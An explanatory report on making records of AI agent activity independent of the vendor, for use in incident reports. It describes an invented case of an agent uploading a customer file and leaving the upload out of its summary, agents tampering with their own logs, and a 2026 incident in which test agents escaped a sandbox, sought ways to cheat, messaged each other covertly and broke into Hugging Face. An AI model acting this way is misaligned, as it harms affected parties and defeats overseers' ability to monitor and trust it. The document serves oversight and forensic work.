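# Independent records of AI agent activity and their use in incident reporting

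## How AI agents act and where their actions leave traces

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with little step-by-step human direction. Companies use agents to write and repair software, configure computers and handle office work. The company that uses an agent is its deployer, and the company that supplies the agent, or the model behind it, is the vendor. When an agent does something nobody asked for, the deployer usually checks a log first, but often the vendor designed that log, stores it or could change it. Can a deployer make a record of an agent's actions and network traffic that people can trust without trusting the vendor? And could such records support the incident reports that some laws and agreements require?

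Records matter more for agents than for ordinary software, because an investigator cannot count on reproducing a failure by running the agent again, as a programmer often can with a faulty program. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine, and stresses that identical inputs need not produce identical traces. The model, the machine and the accumulated context jointly determine which tools run.

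In an invented example, a firm's billing script begins to fail, and an engineer asks a coding agent to repair it. The agent reads the script, runs it, and gets an error about a malformed line in customers.csv, a file of customers' names, addresses and balances. At 14:05 it uploads the whole file to an outside website that checks spreadsheets for mistakes. The site returns a line number, and the agent corrects the script. In its closing message to the engineer, the agent mentions repairing a date format but not the upload. The customers are affected parties (outsiders whose interests the agent's action affects), and neither they nor the firm knows about the upload yet.

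### One upload, layer by layer

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model itself only takes in text and puts out text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the model's inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. They range from about a hundred lines to around a million, but the developers of each had to make the same decisions, such as how the loop runs, which tools exist, what the agent may do without permission and what it remembers. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also lists where the harness keeps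 its state and how results get back to the model. The harness's developers therefore decide much of what a session log will contain.

A tool call is a request by the model for an action. In the example, the model's output names a tool (the shell, which runs typed commands) and gives its argument, a one-line command that sends customers.csv to the website. Nothing has left the firm yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The harness reads the request from the output, runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools, normally because it has produced a final answer.

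The earliest trace of the upload arises on the computer that runs the model. That computer receives the conversation, including any part of customers.csv that the agent has displayed, and generates the tool call. Its operator can keep both, and will probably also have usage and billing entries. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems leave behind, singles out these entries as possibly the only evidence left when investigators cannot reach the model itself. Many models also generate reasoning before they call a tool, and the provider decides how much of it reaches the deployer. Gruber and Hilgert report that, for current Claude and Gemini models, the harness receives summaries and an encrypted representation instead of the verbatim reasoning. An engineer who wants to know why the agent chose an outside website may therefore have to rely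 on a paraphrase.

The harness leaves the most readable trace, a transcript. OpenClaw records each tool call as two entries linked by a shared identifier, one with the tool's name and arguments and one with the output. For shell commands, the second entry may also give the running time and the exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. Transcripts grow quickly. For *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) collected 45 real coding-agent sessions, which contained 102,233 raw records with 20,577 tool executions, about 457 per session. One upload is easy to miss among several hundred tool calls, but searching the transcript for the file's name would find it.

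The transcript would not always show what a program did, because it contains only what passed between model and harness, and a program that the harness starts can do much more than its name suggests. If the agent had run the firm's own test script and that script had sent off the file, the transcript would contain the script's name and whatever it printed, but not necessarily a record of the transfer. Pirch and colleagues describe a worse variant, in which a malicious add-on swaps a trusted tool for an altered one, so that the harness calls a familiar name but runs a different program.

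The operating system sits below the harness. To read a disk or open a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the core of the operating system. In the example, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts an upload program, and that program makes system calls to open customers.csv, read it, connect to the website and send the data. Pirch and colleagues note that nearly every attempt to read stored data goes through a single system call, with the exception of memory mapping. This layer is therefore a good place to record what programs do. Such recording is called endpoint monitoring, and it would catch the swapped tool and the test script. Its records would include the file and the connection but not the engineer's request, so they would not show the purpose of the actions.

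The data then crosses the firm's network, where a firewall or similar device at the boundary can log the time, the destination's address and the volume sent. If the website uses ordinary web encryption, the device cannot read the contents without further measures.

A third party, the website's operator, holds the last layer of records. The website's server probably writes an access-log entry with the time of the request, the path requested and the network address it came from, and it holds the file itself, at least for a while. Neither the firm nor the vendor can alter this evidence, but the firm has no control over how long the site keeps it and may have no right to see it.

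### Who holds the traces

Recovering these traces is mostly ordinary forensic work. Staeves and colleagues, who built their catalogue largely from published literature, judge that investigators can use established techniques to obtain and analyse the evidence needed to determine which actions an AI system performed. These techniques are of little use without access to the right machine, however, and who has that access differs greatly across three hosting arrangements.

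| Layer | Trace of the 14:05 upload | Agent on the firm's machines, vendor's model | Agent hosted by the vendor | Open-weight model run by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Conversation received, tool call generated, usage entry | Vendor | Vendor | Firm, if it logs |
| Harness | Transcript with the command and its output | Firm | Vendor; firm can fetch a copy | Firm |
| Operating system | Upload program started, customers.csv read, connection opened | Firm, if it monitors | Vendor | Firm, if it monitors |
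| Network | Time, destination and volume | Firm | Vendor | Firm |
| Destination | Access-log entry, the file | Website's operator | Website's operator | Website's operator |

Some agents run on the deployer's own machines and call a vendor's model over the internet. Claude Code can work this way. It writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the user's home directory, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Codex also keeps its logs, and a history if the user has enabled one, in a local folder, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. The deployer therefore has a transcript, and the vendor has the model's side of the conversation. Under Anthropic's *Data usage* terms as of May 2026, the company keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days as standard, and Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. If a customer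 complains in week six, the billing firm may find both copies gone. Some users learned of the default only when their transcripts disappeared, dev.ua reports, citing The Register. Anthropic replied that transcripts can contain source code and credentials, so keeping them indefinitely is itself a risk, a fair point that applies to any firm that decides to keep more. OpenClaw's runtime logs, which Gruber and Hilgert used to cross-check its transcripts, last only 24 hours.

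A plain text file also has no protection against editing. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run, so unless the firm restricts it, the agent could in principle change the record of its own session. For OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for tool calls that appear in the runtime log but not in the transcript, which may be a sign of tampering. When the runtime log covers only 24 hours, someone has to make this comparison the same day.

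The vendor also receives telemetry, which is data that software sends about its own operation. Anthropic says Claude Code's telemetry measures speed, reliability and usage and doesn't include code or file paths, so the name customers.csv would not appear in it.

Even when the harness runs on the deployer's machines, some actions happen elsewhere. Anthropic's developer API offers tools for searching the web, fetching web pages and executing code, all of which run on Anthropic's servers. The deployer's program receives a block of data listing what ran and the result. No process starts on the deployer's machine and no connection to the outside site crosses its network, so neither endpoint monitoring nor firewall logs would record the step.

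When the vendor hosts the whole agent, every step is like that. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service, Claude Managed Agents, in which Anthropic runs the loop and keeps each session as an append-only log of all model calls, tool calls and results. Customers can fetch the complete event history, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. That history may well be fuller than any the billing firm would have kept itself, but it is still a copy of what the vendor's system recorded, and the firm has no record of its own to check it against. The lower layers are even further out of the firm's reach. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* explains that each hosted Claude Code session gets a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer), which pauses after a few idle minutes and which Anthropic may later reclaim. All its outbound internet traffic goes through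 a proxy, or relay, that Anthropic runs. The proxy can add a stored password or key to a request after it leaves the virtual machine, so that the request that arrives differs from the one the machine sent. The outside website's access log would show an address belonging to Anthropic's network and no sign of the billing firm.

Anthropic also lets organisations run cloud sessions on their own machines, with traffic leaving through their own network boundary, while the model stays with Anthropic. This configuration, chosen before the session starts, makes a substantial difference to a firm that wants its own record.

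An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. A deployer that runs such a model on its own hardware holds every layer except the destination. No vendor receives the conversation, so no vendor has a copy of it, and the firm may not have one either. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of three popular programs for running models locally, captured the computers' working memory as well as their disks because a user's prompts may never reach the disk. The firm has a log of the model's inputs and outputs only if it chooses to keep one. If it does, outsiders have to trust the firm instead of a vendor, and the firm has its own reasons for wanting the upload to look small.

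### Hashes and signatures

Whoever holds a copy also needs to be able to show, three months later, that nobody has edited it. They can do this mainly with two tools from cryptography.

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string, and even a slight change to the file gives an unrelated one. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, while those for "Hello" begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So the billing firm could compute the hash of its transcript at 14:30 and send it to an outside auditor without showing the auditor the transcript. If somebody later deletes the line that records the upload, the hash of the edited file will not match the auditor's copy. The auditor needs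 to hold a copy because, if the firm kept the only one in the same folder as the transcript, whoever edited the transcript could also replace the hash. Tamper-evident logs extend this method from one file to a growing series of entries.

A hash does not show who made it, but a digital signature does. The signer has two matching keys, a private one for signing and a public one that anyone can use to check the signature. In a toy example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the number 4, the signer raises it to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. To check the signature, anyone can raise 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If a forger had changed the message to 5, the check would still give 4, and the mismatch would reveal the change.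 With keys this small, anyone could work out the private key, but real keys are large enough that nobody can do so in practice. Signers normally sign a document's hash instead of the document itself.

Some agents already sign their web requests. OpenAI's hosted browser for ChatGPT does this, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains where website operators can find the public key. In August 2025, Willison examined a signed request from an earlier version of the agent. The signature expired after an hour and covered the site's name, the type of request, the path and a field that identified ChatGPT, but not the contents of the request. If the billing agent had uploaded its file with such a signature, the website could have shown that OpenAI's browser had contacted a particular page, but the signature would not have shown which file it sent.

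A valid signature shows only that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. If a vendor signs a log that its own software wrote, the signature shows that the log came from the vendor, not that it is complete, because the vendor could as easily sign a version with an entry left out.

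## What makes a record independent of the vendor

A record is independent of the vendor if the vendor cannot produce, withhold or change it without detection. A deployer can test a log against this standard by asking who generates, transmits and stores it, who holds the keys, and who can interpret it. The deployer needs to know where the log came from before asking whether anyone has edited it, because a vendor's signature cannot restore an entry that the vendor left out.

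The program that generates the log entry for the 14:05 upload of customers.csv can omit the entry, or describe the upload vaguely, before anyone else has seen anything. Whoever runs the connection to the log's storage can drop the entry in transit, and whoever stores it can edit it, delete it or let it expire. A signing key lets its holder vouch for entries, including false ones, a decryption key lets its holder read them, and an access key may let its holder delete them. A genuine entry can still be useless to the firm if only the vendor can interpret it, for example because it identifies a message by a number that only the vendor can look up.

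How a record is generated matters most, because no later step can recover an entry that the vendor's program never wrote. A deployer can make up for poor storage by taking copies, which protect it if the vendor later changes or deletes the originals. Deployers usually have little control over what the program logs, although one that runs an open-source harness such as OpenClaw can at least read and change the code that writes the log.

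A record can also be independent without being very useful. The firm's own firewall log does well on all five questions, provided the agent's vendor didn't supply the firewall, but its entry for the upload may contain only the time, the destination and the amount of data sent.

### Open formats, local copies and audits

A log can still be the vendor's record even if it follows an open standard, is stored on the deployer's own disks and comes from an audited company.

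The usual open standard is OpenTelemetry. It defines how programs send measurements, event logs and traces (timed trees of operations), and it gives many of the fields common names, so a deployer can switch monitoring software without changing its agents. The standard specifies how to record an event, but whether the event is recorded at all depends on the program doing the recording. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) points out that the standard is meant to help people understand their own systems, which assumes that the software isn't working against them. The point is sound, though Kovrr sells software for overseeing AI and so has an interest in the shortcomings of free alternatives.

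Storing a record on the customer's premises does not by itself make it independent of the vendor. Claude Code's local transcript is on the firm's disk, but Anthropic's program wrote it and could still change it. Anthropic also warns developers that the transcript's format is internal to Claude Code and changes between versions, so the firm may have trouble reading it.

An outside audit examines a company's procedures. Many corporate customers ask for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's controls worked over some past period. According to *Codex Enterprise Compliance* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's most recent report as of early 2026 covered January to June 2025. If the billing upload had happened through Codex in February 2026, this report would have given the firm some reason to think OpenAI runs its systems carefully. But it would not have contained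 an entry for 14:05, and the period it covered had ended seven months earlier.

### What vendors supply

Coding agents can export OpenTelemetry data to a collector, a program the deployer runs to receive it. According to Anthropic, its Claude Code command-line program observes model requests and tool calls and sends the data directly to the collector, without passing it through an Anthropic server. The deployer decides how long to keep the data. SigNoz, a monitoring company, notes in its list of the settings that the export is off until someone enables it.

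With the event export on and the other settings left at their defaults, the firm would know that a shell command had succeeded at 14:05, but not that it had sent customers.csv anywhere. When a tool finishes, Claude Code sends the tool's name, whether it succeeded, how long it took, and the size of its input and output. The command appears only if the deployer sets a further option, and even then the program cuts argument values longer than 512 characters. Prompts and replies also need extra options, and the event for a reply leaves out the model's reasoning.

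The export can also stop without anyone intending it. A developer's own settings, or a settings file in the code repository the agent is working on, can disable it unless an administrator has locked the choice centrally. If the deployer uses a script to supply the collector's password and the script fails, the collector receives nothing until the script works again. Programs that the agent starts don't inherit the export settings. In the earlier variant where the firm's test script sent off the file, the script would not by default have reported this to the collector, even if its programmers had built OpenTelemetry into it.

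Kovrr gave five agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Anthropic's office agent Claude Cowork) the same task and captured what reached a live collector over six sessions. Four of the five sent the shell command and its output. All five read their telemetry settings from a file or variable that the developer controls, so the developer can turn telemetry off, and a collector cannot distinguish an agent with telemetry off from an idle one. The share of trace fields that used the standard's names for AI telemetry ranged from 5% to 100% across the agents, so a search written for one agent could return nothing from another's data, with no warning.

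In Kovrr's test, two agents did not behave as documented. GitHub Copilot CLI should have refused to export over an unencrypted connection, but it sent 407 kilobytes, including prompts, and logged no warning. Claude Cowork should have included prompts by default, but it did so in one version and not in another. The test was small and no agent in it tried to hide anything, but deployers still have good reason to test their own settings instead of relying on the manual.

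Anthropic also keeps records on its own servers, which business customers can retrieve through its Compliance API. The API's Activity Feed lists actions such as sign-ins, new chats and settings changes, with who took them and when, but not the text of the chats. The API also returns session transcripts, which include prompts, replies, tool calls and results. These have covered Claude Code on users' machines since August 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026). The transcript of the billing session would contain the upload command, which the default OpenTelemetry event omits.

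Anthropic assembles these transcripts from the requests that reach its servers and installs nothing on the user's machine. They therefore contain what Claude received and returned, "not what occurred on the device" (Anthropic, *Retrieve session transcripts*). They omit images, tool definitions, the model's reasoning and the system prompt (the standing instructions for a conversation). Anthropic cuts off each tool input and result at 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more.

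The interface omits Claude Code sessions in which the developer signed in with a developer API key or reached Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It also omits sessions in which Claude Code itself runs in the cloud, where the firm usually has no operating-system or network record of its own. A firm can have those sessions export OpenTelemetry data to its collector, but Anthropic's program also generates that data.

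The Compliance API is off until the customer enables it, and Anthropic does not fill in earlier activity. If an administrator turns it off later, the Activity Feed has a permanent gap, although Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* explains that Anthropic still logs the change. Anthropic keeps the Activity Feed for six years. It also keeps transcripts from users' machines for six years by default, or for any fixed period the customer has chosen for conversations. If the customer uses the settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, Anthropic keeps those transcripts for only 30 days. If the billing firm had an enterprise account, had enabled the Compliance API before 14:05 and used the usual settings, it would still find a transcript when the customer complained in week six.

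The firm could not show that it had received everything. The interface returns neither a total count nor a checksum, according to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, which advises customers to log their own export runs and store a hash of each record. A request for a session from a user's machine returns the same "not found" error whether the session never existed, has expired, falls under a no-retention agreement, or belongs to an organisation that the customer's key cannot read. Customers can supply their own encryption key for the stored transcripts, which gives them some control over who can read them later, but by then Anthropic has already received the conversation and written the transcript.

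OpenAI's equivalent is the Compliance Logs Platform, which is for Enterprise and Edu customers. OpenAI's December 2025 announcement describes "immutable" log files, each covering a window of time, and introduces new logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex usage. OpenAI says that only people signed in to an Enterprise or Edu account can read the detailed documentation, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what the logs leave out. *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview*, from the data-transfer service Fivetran, lists further logs for conversation messages and custom agents. It also says that customers can fetch most of them for only the past 30 days, so a firm that wants a longer record has to keep downloading. Codex tasks in OpenAI's cloud send no telemetry from a device, and Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs* describes the feed as its only source of usage figures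 for them.

"Immutable" describes how OpenAI treats the files once they exist. A customer could download the file for the hour after 14:00 twice, a week apart, and compare the hashes. Matching hashes would be decent evidence that nobody had changed the file in that week, but would not show whether OpenAI's software had recorded the upload in the first place.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, writes to the same audit log as the rest of the suite. Microsoft's list of fields includes the user, the time, the program, the files and messages that Copilot accessed, the model's name, and flags for suspected manipulation. Prompts and replies appear only as identification numbers. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) explains that an administrator can see that a conversation took place and which files it touched, but not the wording. Microsoft says it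 keeps the wording separately, under retention policies that the customer can set.

Customers that have auditing switched on get the Copilot entries without further set-up, and Microsoft keeps them for 180 days by default. The period was 90 days for entries made before 17 October 2023, according to *How long the copilot interactions are stored without a retention policy* (Ilango, 2025), an answer from a Microsoft employee. Keeping them longer requires the premium version. That version automatically keeps email and file records for a year, but it keeps Copilot's entries for only 180 days unless the customer writes a policy for them (judeper, *Control 3.1*).

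None of the four products provides a vendor-independent record, because the vendor's own software generates the entries in each. All four are still useful to a deployer, and OpenTelemetry export lets the deployer control where the entries are stored.

### Reasoning that the deployer cannot read

The model's reasoning is a special case because the deployer can hold a complete copy and still be unable to read it. With current Claude and Gemini models, the billing firm can save the encrypted block of reasoning that arrives with the summary, hash it and later prove which block it received at 14:05. But only the vendor has the key, so the firm cannot read the block or check the summary against it. If a customer's lawyer asked whether the agent had noticed that the file contained home addresses, the best evidence might be in that block, and the firm would depend on the vendor to decrypt it and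 quote it fairly.

Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends saving the inputs to a model's decision when its reasoning is unavailable. Before each request to the model, the harness stores the full context (instructions, retrieved documents, earlier messages), a hash of that context, and the definitions of the available tools. These records can help a good deal in explaining an agent's actions, for example if the context includes a web page that recommends the spreadsheet-checking site. They can't establish why the agent acted as it did, because the same inputs can lead to different actions.

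The gap affects explanations much more than facts. Nobody needs the agent's reasoning to establish that it uploaded the file, when, and to where. Even readable reasoning, which a model produces before acting, may not accurately explain why the model acted. Saving the encrypted block takes little effort and may still be useful, because if a court or regulator ordered the vendor to decrypt it, the firm's copy would identify the exact block.

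### Why vendor records may fall short

People who want independent records usually argue that vendors may benefit from omissions, that vendors' logs also fail by accident, and that vendors decide how long to keep the logs. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and most of it concerns Microsoft, whose logs many outsiders use and test.

If a vendor's agent has sent a customer's data to a stranger, the vendor may face lawsuits and lose sales, and it will fare better if the log has no entry for the event. This gives vendors a motive to falsify their logs, but nobody has shown that Microsoft did so deliberately in any of the cases below. In one of them, however, a vendor kept quiet about a fault in its log.

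In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio happened to notice that Copilot's audit log sometimes failed to name a file Copilot had used to answer a request. Pistachio was developing a feature that relied on the log, and the omission stood out because Korman knew which file Copilot had just summarised. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* adds that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and completed a fix in August. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that when Office 365 IT Pros tested the fix, the log listed the file.

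According to Korman, Microsoft said on a call that it had no plans to tell customers about the flaw. Microsoft first explained that it had not given the flaw a public reference number because the fix would reach customers automatically, so they had nothing to do. That is reasonable for the software but not for the log, because a hospital or bank that used Copilot that spring may still have entries that lack a file's name, and might want to warn anyone who relies on them.

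The evidence that logs fail by accident is stronger. Between 2 and 19 September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software stopped some log data from reaching the company's logging platform, according to a customer notice reported by Business Insider. The services affected included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which companies use to detect attacks. Heimdal Security relayed that Microsoft had exposed the bug while fixing another one in its collection service. Microsoft said that it had informed every affected customer, but the researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and not heard from the company, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This was a failure of transmission, in the terms used above, and customers without a second record could not recover the missing data.

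Another case concerns Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes an August 2025 test in which researchers changed an agent and checked for the log entries that should have appeared according to Microsoft's documentation. Four kinds of change left no entry, including removing the sign-in requirement and turning off a log of the agent's conversations. An intruder with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users, stopped that log and extracted the agent's data without leaving a record. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October, but two reappeared in Datadog's tests in November. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

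These cases suggest that a large, experienced vendor can lose entries without noticing, and that the customer will often not notice either. They come from one company and do not provide a failure rate.

The claim about retention draws on a 2023 intrusion. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes how a federal agency saw suspicious activity in its Microsoft-hosted email in June 2023 and reported it to Microsoft and CISA. A state-linked group known as Storm-0558 had taken more than 60,000 emails from the agency, the State Department, by using a Microsoft signing key to forge account access tokens.

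The department's own alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", detected the group by analysing a log of access to individual emails. ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* describes the rule and the limited availability of the log, which Microsoft then sold only in a premium tier. CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the activity, according to the advisory quoted in HealthITSecurity's *CISA Warns Critical Infrastructure of APT Actors Targeting Outlook Online*. An organisation on a cheaper plan would probably have had to wait for Microsoft to notify it. After heavy criticism, Microsoft began offering more logs for free in 2023 and lengthened the default retention period.

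Storm-0558 is weaker evidence for independent records than it may seem. Microsoft correctly generated the log that exposed the intrusion, and the State Department contributed by paying for the log and writing a good detection rule. The case supports giving customers access to detailed logs for long enough to use them, but it gives no reason to distrust a log because the vendor made it.

Vendors don't always control how long records are kept. Anthropic's documentation lists six retention periods, and Anthropic has sole control of only one, the Activity Feed's. Customers, their users or their administrators can set or shorten the others. Regular exports solve most of the remaining retention problems, but they require storing sensitive transcripts. Exports can't recover entries that were never recorded, so accidental logging failures are the best reason to keep a separate record.

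### Objections

A deployer that discarded the vendor's logs for the sake of independence would usually lose the best description of what its agent did, because the vendor sees the most. Kovrr argues that a tool call and its arguments appear only in the agent's own telemetry. Network inspection shows an encrypted connection to a model, and endpoint monitoring shows that a program started a shell, which developers' tools do all day. This argument is largely right, though Kovrr concedes that the comparison is based on reasoning, not measurement, and that a well-configured endpoint product would narrow the difference.

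The vendor's logs are not enough on their own because they record an agent's requests better than the effects of those requests. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file stored at a cloud provider, its telemetry contains the command and perhaps a success message. The provider's audit log can show whether the account had permission and whether the file was deleted. A common example of such a log is CloudTrail, which is written by Amazon's systems rather than by the program that made the request, although customers have to turn on and pay for entries about individual files. If the two records agree, the firm using the agent can have more confidence in both, and if they don't, it knows what to investigate. This works best when the agent and the cloud come from different companies, since a firm that runs Microsoft's agent in Microsoft's cloud gets both records from Microsoft.

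A firm still needs independent records even if it has a contract with the vendor and the vendor is audited. A contract can oblige the vendor to keep logs for a year, hand them over within days and report any logging failure, and a firm whose agent runs on the vendor's machines should want all of these terms. But to enforce them, the firm has to show that something is missing, which it can seldom do from the vendor's log alone. Audits have a similar limit, since an auditor can find that a vendor's procedures worked well over six months without checking whether a particular action was logged. Datadog's researchers used a more direct test, performing known actions and then looking for the results. A deployer can do the same with its own agents every week.

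The last objection, that deployers also have reasons to falsify records, is correct, and independence from the vendor doesn't address it. The billing firm might prefer that the upload had never happened. It can leave telemetry off, choose a short retention period, or edit the files on its collector. A customer or regulator who reads the firm's record has to trust the firm, just as the firm has to trust the vendor when it reads the vendor's record. The vendor's copy is valuable to them because the firm didn't write it. Anthropic, for instance, logs each use of the Compliance API and any attempt to switch it off.

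An outsider therefore does best with two records, one controlled by the vendor and one by the deployer, because both would have to falsify their records in the same way to hide what happened. Tamper-evident logs can further limit what either party can change afterwards. The protection of separate control is lost when a vendor runs its own agents, as in several incidents of 2026, because the vendor is then also the deployer.

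### Who could falsify a record

An agent or an intruder can also interfere with a record. Darinor warns that a compromised agent "writes its own alibi" if it controls the log, and recommends giving the harness a credential that can add entries to the store but cannot read, change or delete them. The agent should have no other route to that store, such as a database tool.

What an intruder can do depends on which account or key they stole. With a key that has deletion rights, they can use Anthropic's Compliance API to permanently delete chats, files and projects, but the API gives only read access to session transcripts. The version for US government customers is entirely read-only so that, according to Anthropic, a stolen key cannot be used to change anything.

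| Possible falsifier | Possible reason | What it controls | What is usually beyond its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Avoiding liability or bad publicity | The code of its harness, the records on its servers, the key to encrypted reasoning, and nearly everything when it hosts the agent | Copies that the deployer has already exported, the deployer's own endpoint and network records, the destination's logs |
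| Deployer | Avoiding liability, keeping customers | Telemetry settings, many retention periods, the collector, local transcripts, its own endpoint and network records | The vendor's server records, apart from those that customers may delete; the destination's logs |
| Agent | Malicious instructions in something it read, or a task that logging obstructs | Its closing message, and any file or setting that its user account can change, including local transcripts | The vendor's server records, stores for which it has no credential, records made on other machines |
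| Intruder | Hiding a theft or keeping access | Whatever the stolen account or key permits, such as turning off logs, deleting content or signing in as someone else | Stores that need a different credential, copies held by other organisations |

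## Whose records explained the agent incidents of 2026

The best-documented agent incident of 2026 happened in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was both the vendor and the deployer of the agents, so the only records outside its control were Hugging Face's logs and whatever the agents had left on other companies' machines.

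The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the test in a sandbox (an environment meant to be cut off from the internet) and disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full capability. The agents escaped through Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages, and searched the internet for anything that might help them cheat. They also used Artifactory to post messages to one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

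### Two timelines

OpenAI had evidence of trouble about two weeks before Hugging Face did, but Hugging Face knew about the break-in a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. | |
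| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. Responders find that someone has gained administrator access to Artifactory, and take it offline. | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt Artifactory. | |
| 13 July | | Cuts off the intruder's access. |
| 16 July | | Discloses the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it. |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. | |
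| 19 July | A third alert arrives, and responders start shutting down the ExploitGym runs. | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch again. | Replies that it has already replaced two of them. The companies connect the two cases. |
| 21 July | Discloses its agents' role. | |
| 27 July | | Publishes a detailed technical timeline. |

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and ran their first command on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. By then, OpenAI's records contained strong warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and had also found instances of forbidden internet access. The responders on 27 June had learned that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other machines. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that its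 incident response leaders did not see the significance of the message board in early July.

OpenAI's eventual investigation began with an alert on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was separate from the activity involving Hugging Face. On the same day, agents read credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which is a good reason to keep a copy of such a tool's records somewhere else.

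Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody combined them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts the company's security data with eventually connecting the alerts.

OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the culprit by comparing their evidence. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials in an account on a third company's platform, where the agents had been storing files, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that the credentials were already revoked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this reply as the moment when OpenAI understood what had happened. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service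 and the same third-party account. This overlap is strong evidence because the companies had collected their records separately, without trying to match each other's findings.

Hugging Face might have taken much longer without that contact. Its 16 July disclosure left open whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one, so the company had either not yet found OpenAI's network name or not recognised it.

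### The 17,600 actions

Hugging Face needed more than its own logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions by the intruding agents. After escaping, the agents had taken over a sandbox run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from this base while they were stopping the intrusion. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the company's description of its method. The company matched the actions in those logs to shell commands and compared them with its own records from the machines that process datasets and from the interface through which programs use its platform. The reconstruction covers the period from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

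The most detailed record the affected party had was therefore written by the attackers, on a machine that belonged to neither company. Hugging Face checked this record against its platform logs. The company needed some luck to obtain the record and recovered only part of it, so 17,600 is best read as a minimum.

The recovered logs were also hard to read. According to noze, the agents had encrypted much of their data, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after decrypting the data with the agents' own key. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from passing to another company.

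Hugging Face could use these records to establish what had happened to its own systems. The intruder had opened five datasets connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. It had read an internal database but never written to it, and the company ruled out bulk copying using its network flow logs, which record how much data moves between machines. Hugging Face's published software packages still matched their expected hashes. Most of the 17,600 actions failed. An employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud system in a mode that only simulates the result.

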